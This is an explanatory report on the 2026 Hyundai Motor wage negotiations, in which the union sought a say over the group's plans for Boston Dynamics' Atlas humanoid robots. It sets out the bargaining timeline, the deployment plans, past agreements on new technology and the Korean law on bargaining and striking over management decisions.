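# Collective bargaining over humanoid robots at Hyundai Motor in 2026

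## Hyundai Motor, its union and the plan for Atlas robots

Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, negotiates pay every year with the union at its Korean plants. In 2026 humanoid robots became part of those negotiations. In January, Hyundai Motor Group, the family of companies that includes the carmaker, announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in car factories from 2028. The union responded that month that no humanoid robot would enter Hyundai's Korean plants without the union's agreement, and it later added AI-related job guarantees to its demands in the wage talks. Sixty hours of strikes followed before negotiators reached a deal, which union members ratified on 31 August.

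The union got much less than it had asked for in January. The two sides promised to "transparently share information on new projects", as quoted in Just Auto, and to respond jointly. The company also agreed to hire 500 people. The reported terms include neither a union veto over robots nor a limit on how many the company may install.

### The company and the union

Hyundai Motor, founded in 1967, says it employs more than 120,000 people worldwide. The wider group had 72 affiliates and 330,000 employees in 2025, according to slides that Hyundai Motor Group (2026) prepared for investors in May. The affiliates include Kia, a second large carmaker, and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis. By July 2026 Hyundai owned all of Boston Dynamics, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). The group therefore builds Atlas, intends to be its first large customer, and employs the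 people who would work beside it. A carmaker that bought robots from an outside supplier could more easily delay an order to avoid a labor dispute at a plant.

The union, the Hyundai Motor branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, had 39,638 members at the time of the August vote (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). Its leader, Lee Jong-cheol, was elected in December 2025 with 17,879 votes to Lim Bu-gyu's 14,228. He received 54.6% of the ballots, or votes from about 42% of the 42,593 eligible members.

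Asia Economy's *4.5-Day Workweek and Progressive Severance Pay* described him as a "hardliner". He joined the company in 1996, served as a union delegate and headed the union's division at Ulsan Plant 4. In 2008 he received a suspended prison sentence over protests against changes to labour law, which added to his reputation as a hardliner. He had never run for branch chief before.

Asia Economy reported that Lee Jong-cheol campaigned on severance pay that rises with years of service, a regular bonus of 800%, a 35-hour week and more hiring. Production workers would have worked one hour less a day. None of the promises it listed concerned robots. The union's demands for 2026 again included the bonus, shorter hours and hiring, and added the demand on AI to this programme, which Lee had put to the members before the group presented its robot strategy.

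### How a bargaining year runs

Bargaining begins with an opening meeting, held in 2026 on 6 May at the Ulsan plant, the company's main production site in Korea. In the numbered rounds that follow, the union presents its demands and waits for the company to answer them in a single package. The company had made no offer by the eleventh round, on 12 June, and the union declared that the talks had broken down. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노조 올해 임금협상 결렬 선언하고 파업 수순*, quoted the union's complaint that management had refused even to answer the pay claim and the 12 other items together.

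Declaring a breakdown in talks lets the union apply for state mediation but does not end contact between the two sides. Lee Jong-cheol said the same day that he would continue working-level talks and the employment stability committee, a joint company and union body that handles changes affecting jobs.

The union must then meet two conditions to strike lawfully. The Central Labor Relations Commission, the state mediator, must conclude that the sides are too far apart and suspend its mediation. More than half of all union members, including those who don't vote, must also back a strike. The union met both conditions within two weeks. More than 86% of members backed a strike on 24 June, according to Lee (2026) in the Korea Times article *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The commission held its second mediation meeting the next day and suspended the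 process, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Faces Second Failed Mediation, Strike Looms* (2026).

The union had the right to strike, and the threat led Hyundai to ask for talks to resume before anyone stopped work. Choi Young-il, a representative director, made the request in person at the union's office on 29 June. NewsTomato's *현대차, 노조에 임협 재개 요청…이번 주 교섭 전망* (2026) attributed the visit to the company's weak first half, which a strike would have made worse. Operating profit in the first quarter had fallen by 30.8% under American tariffs. The paper expected the union to hold off on striking and watch the negotiations, and the company to make its first offer once talks restarted.

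The negotiators reached a tentative agreement at the seventeenth round, which ran overnight into 25 August. That was 111 days after the opening meeting, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026). The deal takes effect only if the union's members approve it.

They did so on 31 August, with 19,183 votes in favour and 11,914 against. The 61.55% that Choi reported is a share of the ballots cast, whereas strike votes are measured against the whole membership. Because 8,472 members abstained, support for the deal was about 48% by that measure, much lower than support for the strike.

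### A wage round, not a new collective agreement

The company and the union have a wage agreement, which covers a year's pay, and a collective agreement, which is the standing contract on working conditions and procedures. Rules on how the company may bring new machines into a plant would normally be in the collective agreement. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor, at a Crossroads for This Year's Wage and Collective Agreement* (2025) shows that the 2025 talks covered both agreements. The 2026 talks covered only pay and a list of what the union calls separate demands.

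The demand on AI was one of those separate demands. The union could negotiate a deal on it, but the collective agreement was not up for renegotiation in 2026, and its clauses on new technology stayed in force unchanged. This limits what to expect from the August settlement, because a general right of consent over robots belongs most naturally in the collective agreement.

Press reports often blur the distinction between wage agreements and collective agreements. The headline of 이데일리's *현대차 노사 임단협 '평행선'…노조 "전향적 제시 없으면 갈 길 간다* (2026) uses 임단협, the Korean shorthand for combined wage and collective talks, but the article is about a wage agreement. The English version of Choi's report on the August vote uses both "tentative collective bargaining agreement" and "tentative wage agreement" for the same deal. Taken literally, the first phrase would mean that the two sides had rewritten their rules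 on technology.

The next reopening will probably be in 2027, judging from the full round in 2025 and the wage round in 2026, though neither side has published that date. If so, the union will be able to propose new wording on robots before Atlas starts production work anywhere in the group.

Employers would like longer gaps between bargaining rounds. Kim's *Car Industry Labor and Management Agree on Extending Collective Bargaining Cycle* reports a 2020 survey of 637 employees at 130 companies, in which 81.4% of managers and 77.8% of production technology staff wanted at least two years between negotiations. The carmakers' association was one of the two bodies behind the survey, and the answers of individual staff do not commit any union. The interval matters more when technology is changing quickly, because a clause that the parties leave unchanged for three years may have to cover machines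 they did not foresee when they wrote it.

### What the group plans to do with Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group (2026) presented its robot strategy on 5 January at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. The production version of Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, meaning 56 independent ways its joints can move, and human-sized hands with a sense of touch. It can lift 50 kg and changes its own batteries. The group expects to teach it most tasks in less than a day. These features are relevant to the union's worry because the group designed Atlas to fit into existing facilities, whereas a conventional industrial robot usually needs a workstation built around it.

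Three further company documents add details to the timetable. Boston Dynamics (2026) issued a release four days after the presentation, Kia (2026) gave investors its own dates in April, and the group showed its slides in Boston in May.

| Date | Place | Plan | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant), Georgia | Atlas starts on parts sequencing | Hyundai Motor Group, January |
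| 2028 | New robot factory in the United States | Opens with capacity for 30,000 robots a year | Hyundai Motor Group, May |
| 2029 | Kia AutoLand Georgia | Atlas arrives at a second car plant | Kia, April |
| By 2030 | No plant named | Atlas moves on to assembling components | Hyundai Motor Group, January |
| By 2030 | No country named | "further global expansion" | Boston Dynamics, January |
| No date | Hyundai and Kia sites | More than 25,000 robots | Hyundai Motor Group, May |

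Parts sequencing means sorting components into the order in which the assembly line will need them. It is logistics work rather than assembly, and the group chose it as a process where it considers the safety and quality benefits proven. Each further step depends on what the group calls "process-by-process validation". Over time, the group wants Atlas to take on repetitive motions and heavy loads, and then it wants to extend the robot's use "across entire production sites". People would train and supervise the robots, but the group did not say how many workers these roles would employ.

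The robot factory's planned capacity is 30,000 units a year, while 25,000 is the total number of robots intended for the group's own factories. The slides describe the robot factory as one for "diverse robots", so not every unit need be an Atlas. The Investor calculated that the internal deployment would take up about 83% of the yearly capacity, but this treats the 25,000 as one year's order, when the total has no deadline. In September, the Korea Times report *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) still gave the period only as "the next few years". At full output the robot factory could build 25,000 robots in ten months, but how fast they reach the assembly lines will depend on validation, cost and the plants themselves.

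The group wants to use the robots in its own factories first because higher output would lower the cost of making each one. Executive vice president Kim Heung-soo told the investors in Boston that more than 25,000 robots would go to Hyundai and Kia production sites. The slides call this "captive demand", meaning guaranteed orders from within the group. Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* put the production cost at $140,000 per robot at first and $30,000 once output passes 50,000 units. The Investor attributed similar figures to industry estimates, so they are best read as rough forecasts. If they are right, the group's own orders would cover about half of the 50,000 units, and outside customers would have to buy the rest.

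The training centre at the Metaplant in Georgia began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September. Atlas practises preparing materials and sorting parts there on mock-ups of real production areas. The group plans to expand the centre to about ten times its size in 2027.

### Where Korean plants stand

The dated steps in the company documents do not mention a Korean car plant, though the documents do not rule one out. The January strategy has Atlas working across the group's "global network", and the 25,000 robots are for Hyundai and Kia sites in general. The May slides describe Korea as one half of a "dual robotics hub", and the January strategy cites a planned investment of 125.2 trillion won in Korea over five years from 2026, with AI-powered robotics as its main focus. But according to the slides, the group will set up its chain of robot parts, production and training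 "first and largest" in the United States.

In late July, during the dispute, the company said that the first Atlas robots would appear only at the American plant, in 2028, and that the union's current demands concerned pay and working conditions, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. The claim about the first robots matches the timetable, but the description of the demands leaves out that the working conditions on the union's list included job security in the face of AI. Earlier in July, Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) had reported that the company had made no decision on humanoid robots at its domestic plants.

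That still appears to hold in early December. At the end of October, 권 (2026), in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, described a timetable that runs from mass-production readiness for key parts in 2027 to an American car plant in 2028 and precision assembly in 2030. The newest addition is semiconductor production, where Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas from 2027, as 권 (2026) reported on 19 November in *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*.

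Hyundai Motor Group plans to extend its "software-defined factory" system, which runs a plant on shared production data, to its electric vehicle factory in Ulsan, where union members work, according to the Miami Herald. Installing the system does not commit the company to humanoid robots. But the group uses data from such factories to train its robots, so the Ulsan plant could be collecting training data for Atlas well before anyone proposes using the robot there.

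## What existing agreements require for new technology and staffing changes

Before 2026, Hyundai needed the union's agreement for some production changes, but there is little evidence that it needed agreement for every new machine. Under the 2011 collective agreement, a joint committee had to decide matters affecting jobs when the company imported cars or parts, exported cars from its overseas plants, or chose where to build new kinds of vehicle. The evidence on new production methods comes mainly from past practice. The union accepted a new way of supplying parts to the assembly line in 2020, and the two sides agreed on a new way of making car bodies in 2023.

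The wording on new machinery and technology in the agreement now in force matters most for Atlas. *2011년 노사관계 실태조사 결과(Ⅰ)* (김, 2011), a Korea Labor Institute study, quotes several of the 2011 clauses on jobs and production, but none on new machinery. A definite answer about robots would require knowing whether such a clause obliges the company to notify the union, consult it or reach agreement with it, how early it must do so, and what happens if the two sides deadlock.

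### Overseas production, new models and outsourcing

The important phrase in the clauses that 김 quoted is 심의, 의결, which means to deliberate and decide.

| Change | What the 2011 agreement required | Who decided the effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Importing cars or major parts that Korean plants also make | The company should not do this, as a general principle | Joint committee |
| Exporting cars or major parts from an overseas plant to a third country | The company must hold a briefing for the union | Joint committee |
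| Choosing a plant for hybrid, electric or fuel-cell cars | The company weighs market, profit and productivity, and favours Korean plants as far as possible | Joint committee |
| Filling permanent posts | The company gives workers at its in-house subcontractors preference | No body named |
| Replacing an in-house subcontractor | The new contractor keeps the existing workers | No body named |

None of these passages sets a notice period or explains how to break a deadlock.

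A duty to decide jointly is stronger than a duty to consult, because a company that only has to consult can go ahead over the union's objections. If a joint committee must pass a resolution and each side has half the votes, the company would need some support from the union's side, much as it would under a consent rule. 김 did not describe how the committee votes.

The committee had power only over matters affecting the employment of union members. For new models, the company chose the plant and the committee decided what followed for the staff. The union can argue that the two decisions are inseparable, because building a model elsewhere moves the jobs too. The company can argue that it alone makes the business decision and owes the union only a settlement on transfers and retraining. If the clause on new machinery has the same structure, the parties could have the same dispute over whether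 the committee decides if Atlas is brought in, or only what happens to the people whose work it takes over.

The overseas clause also leaves a gap at the Metaplant in Georgia, where the group plans to use Atlas first. The clause covers cars and parts that come to Korea or that an overseas plant sends to a third country. Cars built with the help of robots in Georgia and sold in the United States fall into neither category, but they could still reduce employment in Korea if they replaced exports from Ulsan.

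This gap was already important in 2011. In 2010, Hyundai exported about 1 million of its Korean-made cars and sold 659,000 in Korea. Its overseas output, at 1.88 million cars, had overtaken its Korean output of 1.74 million. 김 concluded that the clause alone could not secure jobs in those conditions. The union wrote in its newsletter in March 2011 that it could not simply oppose overseas plants, and would instead accept the existing ones and press for investment in high-value production in Korea.

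The parties have had several chances to change these clauses since then. Hyundai and the union renegotiated their agreement every two years, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *2016다248998 손해배상 등* (2020), a ruling on a different clause. That interval also supports 2027 as the date of the next reopening.

### Setting the number of workers on a line

Hyundai and its workers also bargain over staffing on the shop floor. The unit is the man-hour, which 김 defined as the work one worker can do in an hour. If a line builds 30 cars an hour and each car takes ten man-hours, the line needs 300 workers. A new process that saves half a man-hour per car lowers that number to 285, and the two sides then have to settle what happens to the other 15 workers.

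For many years, workers outside the union bore some of the adjustment. Hyundai laid off permanent workers in 1998, and when the market recovered it filled new jobs with workers from in-house subcontractors. The company and the union agreed on a subcontracting rate of 16.9%, and man-hour talks on the shop floor allowed more subcontract workers in, according to 김. Their numbers began to fall after 2004, when the labour ministry found that the company was using some of them illegally, but the three main plants still had 7,587 in 2010. Subcontract workers were the first to go when the company adjusted its workforce. This probably made change easier for union members to accept, but it harmed colleagues with less protection.

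Changes to work processes can also take more than a decade. Hyundai and its union first discussed replacing two ten-hour shifts, one of which ran through the night, with two eight-hour shifts in 1998. They put the change on the bargaining agenda in 2003 and agreed in 2005 to start on 1 January 2009. In 2006 they linked it to a monthly salary, and in 2008 they settled on shifts of eight and nine hours as a first step, with a trial at the Jeonju plant. Then the financial crisis hit the car industry and the union's leadership resigned. The plants were still running the old shifts in November 2011.

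The shift change affected pay, the pace of work and investment in equipment at the same time, as humanoid robots would. The company signed an agreement in 2005 that set a fixed start date for the new shifts, but they did not start on time.

### The employment stability committee

The company and the union set up the employment stability committee in January 2019 to prepare for changes in jobs, above all from the move from combustion engines to electric cars. It met in full session every month and took advice from outside experts. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reports their main finding that changes in production technology would make it unavoidable to cut Hyundai's manufacturing workforce by about 20% by 2025. By the end of the committee's first phase in October 2019, the two sides had reached a partial consensus that the workforce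 would shrink through natural attrition, with the company not replacing everyone who retired, and that the remaining workers would need redeployment and retraining.

The consensus did not settle how many retirees the company would replace. Woo, in *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Dongchaeimong*, described a dispute over this in February 2020. The union wanted the company to replace retiring workers, but the company planned no additional hiring. Woo reported that the committee's scenario was a cut of 20% to 40%, and that more than 14,000 workers, or about 30% of production workers, were expected to retire by 2025.

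These figures imply a production workforce of about 47,000. A 20% cut would remove some 9,300 jobs, so the company could avoid layoffs by relying on attrition, as promised, and still replace about a third of the people who retired. A 40% cut would remove nearly 19,000 jobs, almost 5,000 more than retirements would cover, making the promise impossible to keep.

The pandemic delayed the second phase until later in 2020. This phase was to work out how to carry out the reductions and retraining. It had seven outside advisers, including Lee Hang-gu of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics & Trade, and the union added its own group of seven former branch leaders and 13 policy advisers. One adviser from the first phase told Kim of calls for Hyundai to make batteries, motors and parts for self-driving cars in-house, which would give displaced workers other jobs.

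The outside experts could influence what each side thought was realistic, but Kim described them only as advisers. Kim also reported a consensus and no votes, so it is unclear whether the employment stability committee has the decision-making power that the 2011 agreement gave the joint committee. If it is only a forum for talks, the company could discuss a robot plan there and then proceed over the union's objections.

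The company and the union have recently bargained hard in the committee over what each side will get. *Hyundai Motor seeks to cut Ulsan transmission output by 45%* (Jung, 2026) reported in June that the company had brought an outsourcing plan to the committee. Under the plan, Ulsan would make about 200,000 transmissions instead of 360,000, and Hyundai Transys, a parts maker in the same group, would expand. The union objected to losing its best production lines, and some workers refused overtime.

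To soften the opposition, the company was reportedly in talks to give Ulsan part of the transmission work for a popular hybrid model. Two years earlier it had ended Korean production of a small petrol engine and moved the output to suppliers. The transmission case shows that in 2026 the company was still taking a plan of this kind to the committee and offering other work in exchange. Jung reported no outcome for the plan, so it is unclear from this case whether the union can stop such a move.

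### The one-kit case

In July 2020 the union accepted the "one-kit" system at Ulsan Plant 3, a new production method in which the parts for one car reach the assembly line together as a set. Woo and Kim reported in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the change assumed a smaller workforce and that some employees would have to move to other jobs. They wrote that the union's consent was the main reason the change was possible.

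The union had good reasons to refuse, since many of its members were close to retirement and preferred familiar work, and it had long found reassignment a burden. But by 2020 its members had heard the experts' forecast of a 20% cut and seen the pandemic damage car sales. According to Woo and Kim, opinion in the union had moved towards adapting quickly as the best protection against large-scale cuts. Members had held an event to test-drive Teslas and study their technology.

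The case followed the approach the employment stability committee worked out in 2019. The company proposed a process that needed fewer people. The two sides agreed to reduce staff through retirement as far as possible, and workers whose tasks changed would move. In return, the union sought guarantees of future production. At a delegates' meeting on 22 July, its leaders proposed that the company keep Korean output at 1.74 million vehicles a year and bring work back from overseas plants.

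The one-kit case is good evidence that Hyundai sought the union's consent for a new process, but weaker evidence that it was required to. Woo and Kim do not cite a clause of the agreement, identify which body made the decision, or say how many jobs were involved. Even without a legal duty, a company has good reason to win the union's support before reassigning workers within a plant, because resistance on one line can delay the others.

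Attrition may also work less well for humanoid robots than for One-kit. One-kit saved labour once, in one part of the production process, and a wave of retirements could absorb the loss. The group plans to extend Atlas to new tasks in stages, and each stage could cut man-hours again. The company would need enough retirements each time to avoid moving or dismissing people.

### Later pacts on industrial change

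Asia Business Daily's *"Wage Freeze for Employment" Changed Hyundai Motor Union* reported that in the 2020 wage deal, the union accepted a wage freeze and gave priority to employment measures for the electric-car era. Some hardliners objected but did not win a majority. The union and the company also adopted a joint "Social Declaration" on changing their relations.

In January 2021, Lee reported, a union paper called on management to share information about new cars, research and future investment. In return, the union would take more responsibility for quality and productivity and accept "reasonable job reassignment" as the market changed. That year's wage and collective agreement included a special agreement on securing future competitiveness. Members approved the whole package with 56.36% of the votes cast, according to Lee.

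Union membership fell from 48,534 at the time of that vote in July 2021 to 39,638 in August 2026. This drop of about 18% is close to the 20% that the experts had forecast for the manufacturing workforce. The comparison is rough, because union members also include research, sales and maintenance staff, and the dates differ. Still, it suggests that attrition has already produced much of the reduction the committee expected from it, and there may be less room to use it again when robots arrive.

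The 2023 agreement is the clearest example of the two sides negotiating over new manufacturing technology. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement* reported that they had agreed to introduce "hypercasting" from 2026. This method forms a car body in one piece instead of from separate parts that workers and machines weld and assemble. The agreement also provided for 800 new technical workers. Members voted on both provisions together, though the report did not say the jobs were offered in exchange for accepting hypercasting.

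The hypercasting deal is a closer precedent for Atlas than one-kit. The company brought a labour-saving technology into a bargaining round about three years before it planned to use it, and the union accepted the technology by name. With a similar interval, the company would have to raise robots in the 2027 round to use them at a Korean plant by 2030.

A second part of the 2023 deal, the "Special Agreement on Future Co-Growth", dealt with engine and transmission jobs, which electric cars threaten most. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Special Agreement for Future Co-Growth* described a plan for a new multi-purpose plant to build limited editions and very expensive models. The company had not decided when the plant would open, how large it would be or what it would make, so the plan offered only vague reassurance to workers worried about their jobs. The report mentioned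 no new rules on notice or consent.

The 2025 agreement may have added a duty to notify the union of new businesses, but this is unconfirmed. On the day of the vote, Financial News listed a monthly pay rise of 100,000 won, bonuses, shares and shopping vouchers, and noted that the union had not won a later retirement age. It didn't mention a notification duty, but it listed only the headline terms, so the agreement could still include one. Such a duty would give the union less than it claimed in January 2026, because the company could still carry out its plans after notifying the union.

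The company and the union also made a separate deal in 2026 on rebuilding Ulsan Plant 1, before any work had begun. Herald Business' *Agreement reached Friday, two days after union secured strike rights on Wednesday* reported that demolition would start in September 2027. Workers would get priority for places at the new electric vehicle factory and the right to return after the rebuilding. The two sides left pay during the 40-month shutdown and the transfer of production for later talks. Some union members called the deal a step back from what Kia's workers had.

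### How courts and labour commissions read such clauses

Korean courts accept that an employer can agree to limit its freedom. The leading recent case at Hyundai and Kia concerned jobs for bereaved families. A worker who had been exposed to benzene at Kia for about 15 years moved to Hyundai in 2008 and died of leukaemia in 2010. His collective agreement promised a job to one close relative of any union member whose death was caused by work, unless the relative was unfit for the job. A lower court held that the promise violated public policy and was void.

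The Supreme Court of Korea reversed that decision on 27 August 2020. The majority reasoned that because the constitution protects collective bargaining, courts should be slow to strike down what a company and a union have agreed. It held that an employer may choose to limit its freedom to hire, and that the agreement is valid unless it violates a mandatory law or public policy. It distinguished this voluntary limit from a restriction imposed by the state. Two justices dissented because they thought the clause unfair to other job seekers, but they agreed that it did not violate the employer's freedom.

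The court's reasoning would help the union if Hyundai agreed to a consent rule for robots and later tried to get out of it. The dissenters' main objection would also be weaker, since a rule on robots takes no job from an outside applicant. But the majority still allowed courts to strike down a clause that restricts the employer too much, and it relied partly on how rarely the hiring clause applied. Hyundai hired 11 relatives under that clause between 2013 and 2019, out of about 18,000 new employees. A right to block any robot at any plant would restrict the company far more, and the ruling does not show how a court would treat it.

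A court interpreting such a clause starts with the text. If the text is unclear, the court considers why the parties agreed to the clause, what they wanted to achieve and how it fits with the rest of the agreement. It must not read an express term to the workers' disadvantage. In 1987, for example, the Supreme Court considered an agreement that made a company bear the losses from traffic accidents its employees caused through negligence. The lower court had limited this to minor negligence, but the Supreme Court held that it also covered serious negligence because the text did not distinguish between them. By the same method, a duty to "deliberate and decide" should mean that a decision has to follow the deliberation.

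The Supreme Court of Korea's *2017다257869 해고무효확인* (2019) concerned a different safeguard, a collective agreement's protection of employees' positions during a dispute. Yuseong, a maker of engine parts, had dismissed a worker during a lawful strike. The lower court read this protection narrowly, holding that it did not cover personal misconduct unconnected with the strike. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The appeal also challenged the make-up of the disciplinary committee, so the outcome alone does not prove that the narrow reading was wrong.

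If a company and a union disagree about a clause, they can also ask a labour relations commission, a state body, to interpret it. They must apply together unless their agreement lets one side do so alone. The commission has 30 days to answer, and its opinion has the same force as the collective agreement. Either side can challenge the opinion if the commission broke the law or went beyond its powers. Once the opinion is final, a party that ignores it risks up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won.

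This route is quick and carries strong penalties, but it works only for terms that the parties wrote down. In 2019 a civil servants' union asked for an opinion on an agreement that required the government to seek its views before changing laws on working conditions. The union wanted the commission to rule that the government had to do this before publishing a draft. The agreement did not specify when or how the government had to ask, so in 2020 the regional and national commissions both dismissed the request, reasoning that an answer would add a term the parties had never agreed to.

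The union at Hyundai would face the same obstacle if the company gave notice of a robot plan very late and the agreement set no deadline. The commission could explain what "decide" means, but it would not add a notice period or create a procedure for resolving a committee deadlock. Whether the union could strike over such a matter is a separate question of statute.

### The "not a single robot" claim

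Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) quoted a January 2026 letter in which the union told its members that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Chea (2026), in *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스*, reported the warning without that condition, saying the union would not permit a single Atlas robot onto the factory floor. This sounds like a permanent ban, but with the condition included, the warning is a demand for a veto, which the union could give up in return for other things.

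The union's claim covers more than the 2011 clauses, which applied to specific decisions about imports, exports and new models, and gave the joint committee power over the effects on jobs. The union claimed a say over the robots themselves, whatever their effect. If Hyundai wanted to test two Atlas robots in an unused corner of an Ulsan warehouse, without moving or replacing anyone, the union's wording would require an agreement first. A clause limited to matters affecting employment would not clearly require one, although the union could argue that a test is the first step towards replacing people.

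Past practice gives the claim more support. The company got the union's agreement for one-kit, hypercasting and the rebuilding of Plant 1, and it took its plan to outsource transmissions to the employment stability committee. A union leader could reasonably tell members that Hyundai makes changes on this scale in its Korean plants by agreement with the union. It is harder to show that the union has a legal right to this, because none of the reports on these deals identifies a clause that would have stopped the company from acting alone. The parts of the January letter quoted by Reuters and Chea don't cite an article of the agreement either.

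The company did not offer its own interpretation. In July 2026 it said that Atlas would start in the United States and that it had not yet decided about Korea. By that account, there was no Korean robot plan for a committee to consider, and the company could avoid saying whether it accepted the union's claim. That position would be hard to maintain once managers proposed Atlas for a particular line in Korea, because they would then have to settle the line's man-hours and find other work for the people on it.

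## When Korean law allows bargaining and strikes over robots

Korean law requires Hyundai to consult its workers about new machinery and lets the union bargain and strike over its effects on members' jobs. The law does not require the company to get the union's consent to the machinery itself. It is difficult to say when an effect on jobs becomes definite enough to bargain over. Parliament widened the definition of a labour dispute from March 2026, but the labour ministry interpreted the new wording narrowly in guidance it issued in September.

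### The duty to consult

The Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation sets minimum requirements that apply regardless of the collective agreement. It requires a labour-management council at every workplace that has at least 30 employees and sets its own working conditions. Each side has three to ten members, and the council meets every three months. If a union represents most of the workers, its leader sits on the council and appoints the other worker representatives. The table follows the act's 2010 text, which parliament has since amended.

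| Duty | Matters relevant to robots | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Production plans, staffing plans | Explain them at a regular meeting |
| Consult | New machinery and technology; transfers, retraining and dismissals for technological reasons; surveillance equipment | Discuss them with the council |
| Obtain a resolution | The basic plan for training; the creation of joint committees | Win the council's approval |

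The company therefore has to discuss robots in good faith, but it can install them even if the workers' members object. The council may pass a resolution on a matter that only requires consultation, and the company must then carry it out or risk a fine of up to 10 million won. Because the two sides have equal numbers of seats, the workers' members could not normally pass a resolution alone.

The act does not specify how early the company must start consulting. It penalizes skipping meetings and ignoring resolutions, but not installing a machine without discussion. Members representing workers can ask for documents before a meeting, but the company may withhold business secrets. It could try to classify a robot's cost or installation schedule as a business secret.

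The union has a stronger position on training, because the council would have to approve a basic plan to prepare assembly workers for jobs in which they would train or supervise robots. The act also does not affect collective bargaining, so a company that has consulted the council may still have to bargain with the union.

### Strikes against management decisions

A strike's aims help determine whether it is lawful, and a lawful strike protects the union from claims for damages and its members from prosecution. Before 10 March 2026, the Trade Union and Labor Relations Adjustment Act defined an industrial dispute as a disagreement over "the determination of terms and conditions of employment", such as wages, working hours, welfare and dismissal. The definition did not mention business decisions.

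In a line of judgments from the early 2000s, the Supreme Court held that whether to restructure a company, for example by merging departments or laying people off, was management's decision and in principle not a subject for bargaining. A strike whose real aim was to stop the restructuring was unlawful, even if the restructuring was bound to change working conditions. The court made an exception for cases where a company restructured in bad faith and without good reason. Under that approach, a strike to keep Atlas out of Ulsan would probably have been unlawful even if the robots were certain to replace people.

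The National Assembly passed the amendment known as the Yellow Envelope Act on 24 August 2025. According to the law firm Yoon & Yang's summary, *National Assembly Passes "Yellow Envelope Act"* (2025), the amendment allowed labour disputes over business decisions and sharply limited strikers' liability for damages. It also widened the definition of an employer to include companies with "substantial control" over workers they do not employ directly.

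The definition of a dispute was expanded to include "근로조건에 영향을 미치는 사업경영상의 결정" (business decisions that affect working conditions), according to another law firm, Shin & Kim (2026), in *고용노동부 '경영성과급 등 노동쟁의 대상 시행지침' 발표*. Read literally, this covers a decision to buy robots if the robots will affect jobs. The Korea Times' *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026) reported that labour experts read it this way in January, and that large automation projects fell "squarely into that category".

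### The ministry's narrower reading

The labour ministry published its first guidance on the amendment in February 2026 and a more detailed version on 3 September, three days after Hyundai's union members ratified their deal. The September guidance was mainly a response to disputes at other companies. Samsung Electronics' union, for example, had demanded bonuses tied to profit and planned to bargain over the company's investment in a semiconductor project.

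According to the ministry, a company does not have to bargain over a new technology it is considering or has announced while the effect on staff is only a possibility. It may have to bargain once detailed plans, such as a staffing plan, make a change in working conditions objectively foreseeable.

Even then, the employer does not have to bargain over the decision to introduce the technology. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the union can bargain at that stage over job security, transfers that result from restructuring, changes to working hours, and health and safety measures for new ways of working.

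The duty to consult could help the union prove that this stage has arrived. In its examples about new factories, the ministry accepts internal notices and labour-management council documents as evidence of a staffing plan, according to Money Today's *Government* (2026). Hyundai must report its staffing plans to the council. If a report included moving workers to make room for robots, the union could use it to demand bargaining.

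The union may raise subjects that the company is not required to bargain over. Vice minister Kwon Chang-jun said that even an agreement on matters essential to management can be valid if both sides enter it voluntarily. Hyundai could therefore grant the union a veto over robots, and the guidance would not cancel any consent rule already in its collective agreement. But if the union insisted on a subject outside mandatory bargaining, the labour relations commission could respond with administrative guidance, and a strike mainly over that subject might be unlawful.

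The guidance does not bind the courts. Shin & Kim expect commission rulings and court judgments to settle its limits, and they warn companies not to refuse talks merely because a demand seems to conflict with the guidance. Refusing to bargain without good reason is an unfair labour practice. Unions can also point to the wording of the statute, because parliament added business decisions themselves to the definition, not just their consequences. The ministry answers that workers' constitutional rights have to be balanced against the freedom to run a business.

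### Three robot plans under this test

The robots due at the Metaplant in Georgia in 2028 are unlikely to meet the test. Hyundai has announced them but has not linked them to any plan to move or dismiss workers in Korea. Under the guidance, it could decline to bargain, and a strike mainly against those robots would be legally risky. If Hyundai moved a model from Ulsan to Georgia and planned transfers for the workers who built it, the union could bargain over those transfers, but not over how the American plant makes the car.

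A plan to use Atlas at Ulsan with no set date would require consultation in the council, but probably not bargaining. Hyundai took a similar position in early June, before the September guidance existed. Herald Business reported that the company told the union at the eighth round of wage talks that it was premature to predict how AI would affect employment. Even without a date, a plan that listed the jobs to be cut could be concrete enough to bargain over, while a plan with a start date but no staffing details might not be.

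Suppose Hyundai announces that Atlas will sort parts for one Ulsan line from March 2030, and names 40 workers who will move to another shop and a different shift. The change in their working conditions is foreseeable, so the union could demand talks about where they go, what hours they work and how the company will keep people safe near the robots. If the talks failed, the union could strike for better terms once it had met the procedural conditions. Under the guidance, it still could not strike mainly to make the company cancel the robots.

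That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. A strike over the 40 transfers would stop the same line as a strike against the robots, and either might force the company to postpone the installation. Shin & Kim make a broader criticism of the guidance, arguing that such business decisions so often lead to transfers or job cuts that the ministry may only have delayed the point at which unions can bargain or strike.

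The union would need to choose its demands carefully, because a court identifying the main aim of such a strike could take the January letter as evidence that the union wanted to keep the robots out. Specific demands about transfers and job security would be better evidence that the union wanted to protect its members.

### Objections from employers and unions

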